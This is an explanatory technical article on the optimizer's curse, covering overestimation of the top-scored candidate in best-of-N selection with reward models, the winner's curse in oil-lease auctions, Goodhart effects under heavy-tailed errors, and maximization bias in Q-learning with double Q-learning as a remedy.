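# Overestimation of the best-scored option when selecting with a learned reward or value model

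## Choosing the option with the highest estimated value

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the best-scored option in a set to be worth less than its score. It appears whenever someone estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually high partly because the option is good and partly because the error happened to raise it. This happens even when the estimates are not biased upward on average. Decision analysts coined the name, while statisticians call the effect the winner's curse and reinforcement learning researchers call it maximization bias.

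Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the moon has phases. The language model behind the chatbot writes four answers, a second model scores them 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 0.9, and the user sees the answer that got 2.1. The second model is a reward model, which scores outputs, usually after training on human preferences. This procedure is called best-of-N, here with N = 4. A robot that scores ten possible grasps and carries out the top one does the same thing, and so does a company that forecasts the profit of thirty projects and funds the most promising. Over many prompts, the score of the answer the chatbot shows is, on average, higher than the answer's actual quality.

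### How the scores arise

To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A neural network gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the network until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer: a difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 2 means about 88%. Error gets in at several points. People disagree, with each other and with their own earlier choices. The comparisons are finite in number, so chance patterns in them leave a mark on the network. The network may also pick up on a feature such as length, which often goes along with approval without being the reason for it, and it has to extrapolate when an answer looks unlike anything in the training data.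 (Only differences enter the Bradley–Terry rule, so the scores have no natural zero. Anyone who wants to compare them with true values must first put both on one scale.)

A value function predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. In chess, it might estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The simplest way to learn one is to play many games, record what followed each move, and fit a network to the results. A common alternative is to update the network before the game ends, using the next step's reward plus the network's current prediction for the resulting position as the training target. Researchers call this update a backup. Both kinds of target are noisy because the same move can be followed by a win or a loss. Few games pass through any one position, so the network estimates its value from similar positions, sometimes wrongly. Backups also carry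 errors from old predictions into new ones.

### Three worthless options

The N options are called candidates. Candidate i has true value V(i) and score S(i), and its error is S(i) − V(i). The winner is the candidate with the highest score, whether or not it is truly the best. Hardly anyone ever observes true value, so the term needs a careful definition. Smith and Winkler (2006), who named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, use it to mean the figure an analyst would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. For the answer about the moon, it might be the average verdict of everyone whose opinion the developers care about.

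A score is unbiased if, for any fixed set of true values, its error averages zero over repetitions of the whole estimation process. For a reward model, each repetition means a new training run on new data, because a trained model typically gives a particular answer the same score every time.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's basic example, in which three candidates are all worth exactly zero. Each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is therefore right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Roughly, this is because the highest score falls below zero only when all three scores do, which happens one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the decision maker expects a gain and gets nothing. With three candidates, the average disappointment is 0.85 times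 the standard deviation of the scores, and it grows as candidates are added.

All three candidates were worth the same, so the choice itself did no harm. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer need not be deciding badly, and that the error is in the naive estimate of the decision's outcome.

### Why unbiased scores do not help

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when each candidate's estimate is right on average, because errors help determine which candidate scores highest. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes the explanation in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook that some errors are pessimistic and some optimistic, and choosing the highest estimate favours the optimistic ones. Unbiasedness means that a candidate's score is right on average over all the scores it might have received,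 so it doesn't guarantee that the score is right on average when the candidate wins, which is the only time the decision maker acts on it.

Smith and Winkler trace the puzzle to conditioning. A score is unbiased if, for a fixed true value, it averages to that value. But someone choosing between options knows the scores and not the true values, so the relevant average is that of the true value given the scores. Unbiasedness doesn't guarantee that this average equals the score.

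Suppose candidate A is truly worth 5 and candidate B is truly worth 4, and each score is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. There are four equally likely combinations of errors.

| Score of A (worth 5) | Score of B (worth 4) | Winner | Winner's score minus its own true value | Winner's score minus the best true value | Best true value minus the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
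| 6 | 5 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Average* | | | *0.5* | *0.25* | *0.25* |

Over the four rows, A's scores average 5 and B's average 4, which match their true values. But B wins only in the third row, where its score is too high. B loses the row where its score of 3 could have offset that error, so the low score is never included among the winning scores.

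### Overstatement, gap and regret

The last three columns of the table show quantities that are easy to confuse. Here w is the winner and b is the truly best candidate.

- Overstatement is S(w) − V(w), the winner's score minus the winner's own true value.
- The gap to the best is S(w) − V(b), the winner's score minus the highest true value on offer.
- Regret is V(b) − V(w), the true value lost by not choosing the truly best candidate.

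Subtract the gap from the overstatement and the winner's score cancels:

[S(w) − V(w)] − [S(w) − V(b)] = V(b) − V(w).

Overstatement minus gap equals regret. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) states this identity for randomized experiments in which a manager deploys whichever treatment did best. It calls the overstatement the selective winner's curse and the gap the global winner's curse. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every individual choice, including each row of the table, whether or not the scores are biased. In the third row, the chosen candidate, B, has a score of 5, which equals the best true value. The gap is therefore zero, and comparing the score with the best available outcome reveals no error. But B is worth only 4, so the whole overstatement of 1 is regret.

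The identity also gives most of a proof that the curse is general. Regret is never negative, so the overstatement is at least as large as the gap. The gap in turn is at least S(b) − V(b), because the winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate:

S(w) − V(w) ≥ S(w) − V(b) ≥ S(b) − V(b).

If scores are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the average overstatement cannot be negative. This proof, given by Ben-Haim, does not assume a normal distribution or independent errors, and it requires an unbiased score only for the truly best candidate. Berman and colleagues prove the second half differently. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. The curse disappears only in special cases, such as when the true values are so far apart that the truly best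 candidate always wins.

A ministry that has tested a dozen programmes and must budget for the winner's results needs to know how much the winner's score is overstated. If it only wants to pick the best programme and won't use the score, only regret matters. Subtracting 0.5 from every score in the table would remove the average overstatement but leave regret unchanged, since the same candidates would win. Berman and colleagues argue that a correction has to suit its purpose, and in their simulations no single method did best on every measure.

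Smith and Winkler's own paper seems to contain this confusion. In a second version of their example, the three true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the scores again have a standard deviation of 1. For Δ = 1, the 2006 paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", raised that to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation model, which they did not describe. The withdrawn figures look very much like the average gap between the winning score and the best true value, which equals disappointment minus regret. At Δ = 2, for instance, the truly best candidate wins 92% of the time, and nearly every miss selects the middle candidate, whose true value is 2 lower, so average regret is about 0.08 × 2 = 0.16. Subtracting that from the corrected disappointment of 0.21 gives 0.05, which is the withdrawn figure. This reading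 would also explain why the figure of 0.85 for equal candidates did not change in the correction, because regret is then zero and disappointment equals the gap.

### Oil leases and the winner's curse in auctions

The oldest well-known account of the effect concerns auctions. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so little. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be correct on average over all the tracts it bids on but too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, modeled the hypothesis formally and found that it held well beyond the case the engineers had in mind.

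Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reviews field evidence that is consistent with the winner's curse but not conclusive. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Estimates of the same land therefore varied widely, though Thaler grants that such figures do not prove anyone irrational. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. A later study of the same sales, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found profits, but it also found that 12 of the 18 firms and consortiums that bid most often would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

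In a classroom experiment, Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winner can therefore overpay even when estimates are, on average, well below the true value.

In an auction, several rival bidders each estimate a single common value, and the tract goes to one of the most optimistic. In the chatbot case, a single decision maker holds N estimates of N different values. The calculation is the same when all N true values are equal, so if three firms make unbiased, independent, normal estimates of one tract, the highest is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, as with three worthless candidates. When the true values differ, a high score is also evidence that a candidate is good, whereas a rival's low estimate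 of the same tract is never evidence that the tract is good. Regret in the sense above doesn't apply to an auction of a single tract, because there is no better tract to miss. Unlike a lone decision maker, bidders must also consider how many others are bidding and how they behave when deciding how far to lower a bid.

### From capital budgeting to reinforcement learning

The version with one decision maker and many candidates came up in corporate finance soon afterwards. Brown observed in a 1974 note that the revenue estimates of investment projects look too optimistic after the fact because firms do not adopt projects with low estimates. In 1984, Harrison and March extended the idea to organizations in general and introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the realized value minus the estimate. This equals the overstatement with its sign reversed, plus random variation in the outcome.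 Smith and Winkler, writing in 2006, cite both as forerunners. They thought decision analysts understood the effect poorly and suggested that it might be one reason executives are sceptical of analysts' recommendations.

Gelman recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu were working on the same problem independently and published on it in 2007. They studied a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and someone then picks whichever of two actions has the higher estimated payoff. Averaging the estimated payoffs of the chosen actions over all situations overestimates the value of the whole tree.

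Reinforcement-learning researchers had independently found the effect by the early 1990s. A value function has the same nested form as Gelman's tree, a maximum inside an average. But a learning program that uses its own highest prediction as the next training target also feeds the overestimate back into the model.

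## How large the overestimation is

### A proof from convexity

Berman and colleagues use the convexity of the maximum to prove that the average overstatement cannot be negative. A function is convex if its value at the average of two inputs never exceeds the average of its values at those inputs. For example, two rows from the earlier table give candidates A and B scores of (6, 3) and (4, 5). The average of the two rows is (5, 4), and its maximum is 5. The maxima of the separate rows are 6 and 5, which average 5.5. The average of the maxima is higher because A has the top score in one row and B has it in the other, while only A has the top score in the averaged row.

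The same holds for any two lists of scores, x and y. Entry i of the averaged list is (x(i) + y(i))/2. Since x(i) is at most the maximum of x, and y(i) is at most the maximum of y, no entry can exceed the average of the two maxima. Jensen's inequality extends this from two lists to any random list. Writing E for the average over repetitions of the estimation,

E[max S(i)] ≥ max E[S(i)].

If the scores are unbiased, E[S(i)] equals V(i), so the right-hand side is V(b), the true value of the truly best candidate. The winner is worth no more than that, so

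E[S(w)] ≥ V(b) ≥ E[V(w)].

None of this gives a size for the overstatement, which depends on how the true values and errors are distributed.

### Normal true values and normal errors

Suppose the N true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each score adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation e. (An error common to all candidates would not change which one wins, and the model leaves it out.)

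The scores are then independent normal draws with variance s² + e². The winner's score therefore averages

E[S(w)] = m + k(N) · √(s² + e²),

where k(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The figures that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler put k at 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.77 for sixteen.

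Only part of the winner's lead over the mean is real. For a single candidate, the covariance of true value and score is s², and the variance of the score is s² + e². The line that best predicts true value from score therefore has slope

h = s² / (s² + e²),

and candidates with score S are worth m + h(S − m) on average. This also holds for the winner. Which candidate wins depends only on the scores, and once the winner's score is known, the other scores carry no further information about its true value. So

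E[V(w)] = m + k(N) · s² / √(s² + e²),

E[S(w) − V(w)] = k(N) · e² / √(s² + e²).

With s = e = 1, m = 0 and N = 16, the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Here h is one half, so the winner's true value averages half of that, 1.25, and the overstatement is also 1.25. The truly best of the sixteen is worth 1.77 on average, so the average regret is 0.52. Choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0.

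Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders have long used the same calculation. If a breeder keeps the animals that measure best on a trait, their offspring inherit only a fraction of the parents' lead over the average, because the rest came from luck and circumstances. The breeder's equation multiplies the measured lead by this fraction, the heritability, which corresponds to h.

Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* gives the example of a charity evaluator that runs 2,000 randomized trials, one for each intervention, again with s = e = 1. With 2,000 candidates, k is about 3.44, so the best-scoring intervention should score about 4.9 above the average and have a true value about 2.4 above it.

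Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. They picked the rewrite that scored best of four on a small set of questions, then measured its lead again on questions not used in the selection. Across nine settings, the share of the lead that survived differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average. The normal model overestimated this share where the true effects had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

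### The number of candidates

The common textbook approximation k(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) is accurate only for very large N and is much too high at the values of N typical in practice.

| N | k(N) | √(2 ln N) | Overstatement when s = e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 3.44 |

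*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a finer approximation from extreme value theory, which subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) from √(2 ln N). It gives 1.60 for N = 16 and 3.12 for N = 1,000. Both values are slightly below k(N) because they approximate the most likely value of the maximum, which is a little lower than its average.

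k(N) grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74, and going from 1,000 to a million adds only 1.62. In this model the winner's true value and its overstatement are both proportional to k(N), so adding candidates always increases both.

### The noise and the gaps between true values

Noise has a less obvious effect. The table keeps s = 1 and N = 16 and varies the standard deviation of the errors.

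| e | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 5.03 | 1.21 |

As the noise e increases, the winner's score rises while its true value falls. Someone comparing two reward models by their top scores would therefore prefer the worse one. Halving the noise from 1 to 0.5 cuts the overstatement by more than two thirds, because the overstatement is roughly proportional to e² when e is small. Once the noise is much larger than the spread of true values, the overstatement is close to k(N) · e, so halving the noise only about halves it.

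That figure, k(N) · e, is also the upper limit on the average overstatement when errors are independent and normal, whatever the true values are. The overstatement is the winner's error, which can't be larger than the largest error among the N candidates, and the largest error averages k(N) · e. The average overstatement reaches this limit when all true values are equal, because then the candidate with the largest error wins. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a similar bound for competing models whose test scores build up over time, and adds that the premium from selection vanishes in the long run if one model is truly best.

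Smith and Winkler issued a correction in 2007 about how quickly the overstatement falls below the ceiling. Their three candidates have true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, with errors of standard deviation 1.

| Δ | Chance that the truly best candidate wins | Overstatement as published in 2006 | Overstatement as corrected in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
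| 1.6 | 87% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 2.4 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants had pointed out the mistake. The problem is considerably worse in the corrected figures. When neighbouring candidates are one standard deviation apart, the overestimation is only about a third below its maximum, whereas the 2006 figures implied it was three quarters below. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reprint the wrong column.

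### When more candidates lower the winner's true value

In the normal model, extra candidates never make the choice worse, but with reward models they can. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) saw accuracy on school mathematics problems peak at 79.3% and fall to 71.5% at N = 512 candidates.

A standard identity, which Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take as their starting point, gives the condition for a decline. Sort all the candidates that a generator might produce by score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of those at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) refers to candidates that outscore 99% of the rest. The quantile of the winner among N independent draws has density N·u^(N−1), so

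E[V(w)] = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the weight moves toward u = 1. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of candidates almost half the time. An additional candidate matters only if it beats the current winner, in which case it changes the expected true value by the difference in Q between their quantiles. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of true value against N can't have more turning points than Q has. Adding candidates can lower the expected true value only if a higher score goes with a lower average true value over some part of the score range, usually near the top.

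Unequal noise is enough to produce this. Suppose a generator produces two kinds of option with equal probability. The precise kind has true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores contain no error. The noisy kind is always worth −2, and its scores have errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. An option picked at random is worth −1 on average.

Above some point, a higher score implies a lower average true value. Of the options that score 1, 75% are precise, and the average true value is 0.25. At a score of 2, precise and noisy options are about equally common, and the average is roughly 0. At a score of 3, only 12% are precise and the average is −1.41, because a precise option needs an exceptionally high true value to score 3, while a noisy one needs only an error of 5, which is less than two of its standard deviations.

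| N | Chance that a noisy option wins | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.32 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 39% | 1.20 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 65% | 2.66 | −0.71 |
| 64 | 93% | 4.24 | −1.67 |

The winner's true value peaks at about −0.30 when N = 5. By N = 32 it has fallen to −1.21, worse than an option picked at random, and it approaches −2 as N grows. The winning score rises throughout, so anyone watching only the scores would think the results were steadily improving.

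Yano and colleagues analyze the same contest for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. Going from one candidate to two always helps, because the difference in means decides most comparisons between two answers. With enough candidates the larger standard deviation prevails, and the chance of picking a right answer falls to zero. The two highest scores draw level at roughly

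N* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)].

This is a leading-order approximation and a poor one at small N. For the example above it gives 1.6, but the actual peak is at 5. Yano and colleagues don't trust it below 32 candidates. It does show how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of the errors. If the noisy options' errors had a standard deviation of 1.5, N* would be about 3,000, and a test with a few hundred candidates would show only improvement. Yano and colleagues found this kind of unequal spread in practice, with wrong answers often having more widely spread scores than right ones under the reward models they examined.

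Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for true values in a bounded range and normally distributed errors whose standard deviation depends on the true value. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value converges to the true value with the noisiest scores. If the noise is greatest for mediocre candidates, the winner ends up mediocre, and if it is greatest for bad ones, the winner ends up worse than a random pick. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, the winner's true value declined in four of the six settings where bad candidates had the noisiest scores. In one setting where selection failed, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy does little to ensure accuracy among the highest-scored candidates.

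### Heavy-tailed errors

Selection can also fail when every candidate has the same error distribution, if that distribution has heavy tails. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

A candidate worth 0 needs an error above 10 to score above 10, while a candidate worth 1 needs an error above 9. If errors are standard normal, the better candidate is about 14,800 times as likely to score above 10, so such a score is overwhelming evidence for it. If the chance of an error above x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, the better candidate is only 1.37 times as likely to score above 10, and 1.03 times as likely to score above 100. Extreme scores are then almost no evidence of true value, because a huge error could have lifted either candidate.

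Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They model selection as taking a random candidate among those with scores above a threshold t, and then raise t, which has much the same effect as raising N. Write V for the true value and X for the error. The theorem assumes that:

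- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having heavy tails. If the sum of two independent draws of X is extremely large, one of the draws almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Lognormal and Pareto distributions qualify.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. For some power p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

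Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] converges to E[V] as t grows. Mild selection may raise the average true value, but under extreme selection that gain shrinks to zero, and the chosen candidate is worth no more on average than a random one. The proof splits the possible true values into four regions. In a wide central region, the tail of X is so flat that every value of V gives nearly the same chance of reaching the threshold, so conditioning on a high score hardly changes the distribution of V. The contribution of the other three regions goes to zero as t grows.

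For light-tailed errors the result is the reverse. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and if V is independent of X and has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without bound as t rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that grew into the paper, explains the contrast by comparing the likeliest ways to reach a high score. Under a normal distribution each further unit is harder to get than the last, so a high score most likely combines some true value with some error. With heavy tails each further unit is easier to get than the last, so a high score most likely comes almost entirely from one source, which is error if the errors have the heavier tail.

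True values often have an upper limit, as when an answer is either right or wrong. For this case, Gui and colleagues find that if errors are independent, the winner's true value depends on the tails of the error distribution as the number of candidates grows. With normal errors, it approaches the highest possible value. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually returns to the average, though this can take a very large number of candidates. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, t-distributed errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a decline, while those with 30 degrees of freedom produced only improvement, although the theory predicts an eventual return to the average for both.

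Kwa and colleagues also examine a penalty that developers usually add when training a language model against a reward model. It discourages the model from moving away from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output distributions. If the original model's rewards have heavy tails, this safeguard fails in principle. Raising the probability of rewards above a high level t to about c/t increases the average reward by roughly c, while the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. A model can thus earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. If true value has light tails, such a small change in the distribution can hardly improve it. This part of the argument does not require reward error and true value to be independent. It shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would usually produce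 one.

A commenter on the essay objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up at the average is only a return to the starting point. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely, and that the result can't be worse than average when the error is independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a follow-up post, proves the second point. If the error is fixed at some value x, a score above t means a true value above t − x, and the average true value above any cutoff is at least the overall average. This holds for every x, so it also holds when averaged over all the errors.

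### Errors that depend on the true value

Critics of the essay attacked its independence assumption most. One wrote that an expert judge might rate ordinary research proposals accurately but fail completely on one built to manipulate the judge, and that random noise is a poor model of such a failure.

Light-tailed errors do not help much if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The scores are unbiased at every true value, and the errors have light tails. Yet a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre candidate with a large error, because the best candidates have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold goes to 0 as the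 threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, since the mediocre candidates with V nearest to 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. Either way, the expected true value stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error had the same standard deviation at every true value, so removing the error from the best candidates makes selection worse.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, and a targeted search for high-scoring strings found none with extreme rewards. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. If the errors are light-tailed, independent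 noise can't explain why the true quality of outputs falls under strong selection. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that error and true quality are dependent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may themselves make an output worse.

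## Value functions trained on their own maximum

Many reinforcement-learning programs use the score of the best-scored option as a training target. Any overestimate in that score then becomes part of the value function and raises later targets as well. This doesn't happen in best-of-N, because the reward model isn't trained on the scores it gives.

### Where the maximum enters

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns a value function Q(s, a) that scores each action a in each state s. The score assumes that the agent (the program choosing the actions) acts as well as possible afterwards. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay.

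1. In state s, the agent takes action a, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. The program looks up the scores of all the actions available in s′ and takes the highest.
3. It computes the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′.
4. It moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way toward the target: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The actions in s′ are the candidates, and step 2 picks the winner, w. Ideally the target would use V(b), the best true value available in s′. When scores are unbiased but noisy, the highest score exceeds V(b) on average by the gap to the best, S(w) − V(b), and the backup adds γ times this gap to the target for Q(s, a). When the agent later reaches s from an earlier state, the inflated Q(s, a) is included in a new maximum, and the excess moves back another step. Noise in the reward r also enters the target,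 but it averages out over repeated visits because the backup doesn't select rewards for being high.

An agent could avoid the maximum by using the average score of the actions it tends to take, as in SARSA. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) compares the two by adding zero-mean noise to the scores each time the agent computes a target. The scores converged faster with the maximum but ended up above the optimal values, while the noise had little effect when the agent used the average. The maximum is still attractive because it lets the agent learn about better behaviour than its own.

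Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning illustrates the damage with two states. In state A, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to state B without a reward. Every action in B ends the episode with a random reward that is slightly negative on average. Suppose B has ten actions, each with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, and ignore discounting. Going left then has an expected reward of −0.1, so the agent should go right.

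If the agent has tried each action in B once and scores it by its average reward, the highest of the ten scores averages −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44. This average falls to 0.39 after ten tries of each action and 0.05 after a hundred. It reaches zero after about 240 tries of each action, or 2,400 visits to B. Until then, the target typically makes going left look better than going right.

### The bound for uniform errors

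The first analysis of this effect in Q-learning came from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the errors of the n actions in s′ are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The highest of n uniform draws lies, on average, a fraction n/(n + 1) of the way up the interval. If all actions have the same true value, the highest score is therefore too high by

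c = ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average, and the target is too high by γc. For other true values the average excess in the target lies between 0 and γc. It is zero when the best action leads the second best by so much that their error intervals do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected values near the upper limit in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and near zero in games, where few moves are good.

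The number of actions matters most when one value function scores the joint action of several agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the overestimation for normally distributed errors, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of agents.

### How the bias accumulates

Suppose that all scores are too high by the same amount B on average, and that each also carries a fresh error with mean zero. Adding B to every action in a state does not change which one wins. The highest score therefore exceeds the best true value by B + b, where b is the part due to the fresh errors. The backup discounts this excess, so the new bias is

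B(new) = γ(B + b).

Starting from zero, the bias is γb after one round of backups, γb + γ²b after two, and so on. The sum converges to

γb / (1 − γ).

For b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the long-run bias is 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.95, or 99 times the error added at each backup. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.45. In Thrun and Schwartz's model with five equally good actions, uniform errors between −0.075 and 0.075 give b = 0.05.

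The formula assumes that b is the same in every state and every round, that the errors never shrink, and that the process never ends. If each backup fully replaces the old score, half of the final bias is present after about 69 rounds. A state 100 backups from the end of an episode reaches a bias of about 3.1. When a table holds a separate entry for every state and action, the errors shrink with experience, and Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values if the learning rates are suitable. A neural network may keep making new errors because updating the score of one state also changes the scores of others.

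A bias of 4.95 on every score would not change which action scores highest, but when episodes end, the bias is larger for states farther from the end. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. An action that reaches the goal at once has a true value of 1, and one that takes a step longer has a true value of γ. If the backup for the longer route overestimates the next state by c, its score becomes γ(1 + c). The longer route then scores higher than the direct one when γ > 1/(1 + c). Thrun and Schwartz prove that under repeated maximal overestimation, Q-learning should fail above this value of γ. At γ = 0.99, c must stay below about 0.01 for the direct route to score higher.

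They also calculated how accurate the scores must be on a path of 60 steps with five actions per state. Even if the agent has already learned the right scores for all later steps, ε must be below 0.0094 for it to find the best path, whatever the discount factor. In their experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Learning failed completely with a discount factor of 0.98. One type of network frequently gave scores that were too high by 10 or more, although no reward in the task exceeded 1.

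### One estimate selects, another evaluates

In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed estimating every action's value twice, from separate data. One set of estimates determines the winner, and the program then reads off the winner's value from the other set. The errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so they average zero for whichever action wins. (Statisticians do the same for a single choice by splitting a sample.)

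The average overstatement is therefore zero. But the target should contain the best true value in s′, and the double estimate falls short of that value on average by exactly the average regret, because overstatement minus gap equals regret (the identity from the opening section). In the earlier example, A is worth 5, B is worth 4, and A wins in three of four cases. The highest single score averages 5.25, which is 0.25 too high. A second, independent score for the winner averages (3 × 5 + 4)/4 = 4.75, which is 0.25 too low.

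Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low on average whenever a worse action has some chance of being selected. If all actions are equally good, the estimate is unbiased.

Double Q-learning applies the idea to backups. It keeps two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random after each step. If it picks Q₁, then Q₁ determines the winning action a* in s′ and Q₂ supplies its score:

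Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)].

If it picks Q₂, the roles are reversed. Each experience trains only one of the two functions, which keeps their errors apart.

In the two-state example, the estimate for going left now averages −0.1 from the start, but it remains noisy. If the second set contains only one try of each action, the estimate is above zero 46% of the time. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reruns the example with agents that act at random 10% of the time, so even a perfect agent goes left 5% of the time. Double Q-learning came much closer to that 5% than Q-learning did, but stayed slightly above it even after it had settled.

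Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 kinds of one-dollar bet and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action. A different learning-rate schedule reduced this to about $9.60, and double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. Q-learning overestimated all the bets by almost the same amount, but walking away has a certain value of zero and no later state from which to inherit a bias, so an agent that chose actions by these scores would always keep betting.

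Underestimation can also be harmful, and double Q-learning can get stuck at non-optimal solutions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes a later method, Doubly Bounded Q-learning, designed to reduce underestimation and eliminate these solutions.

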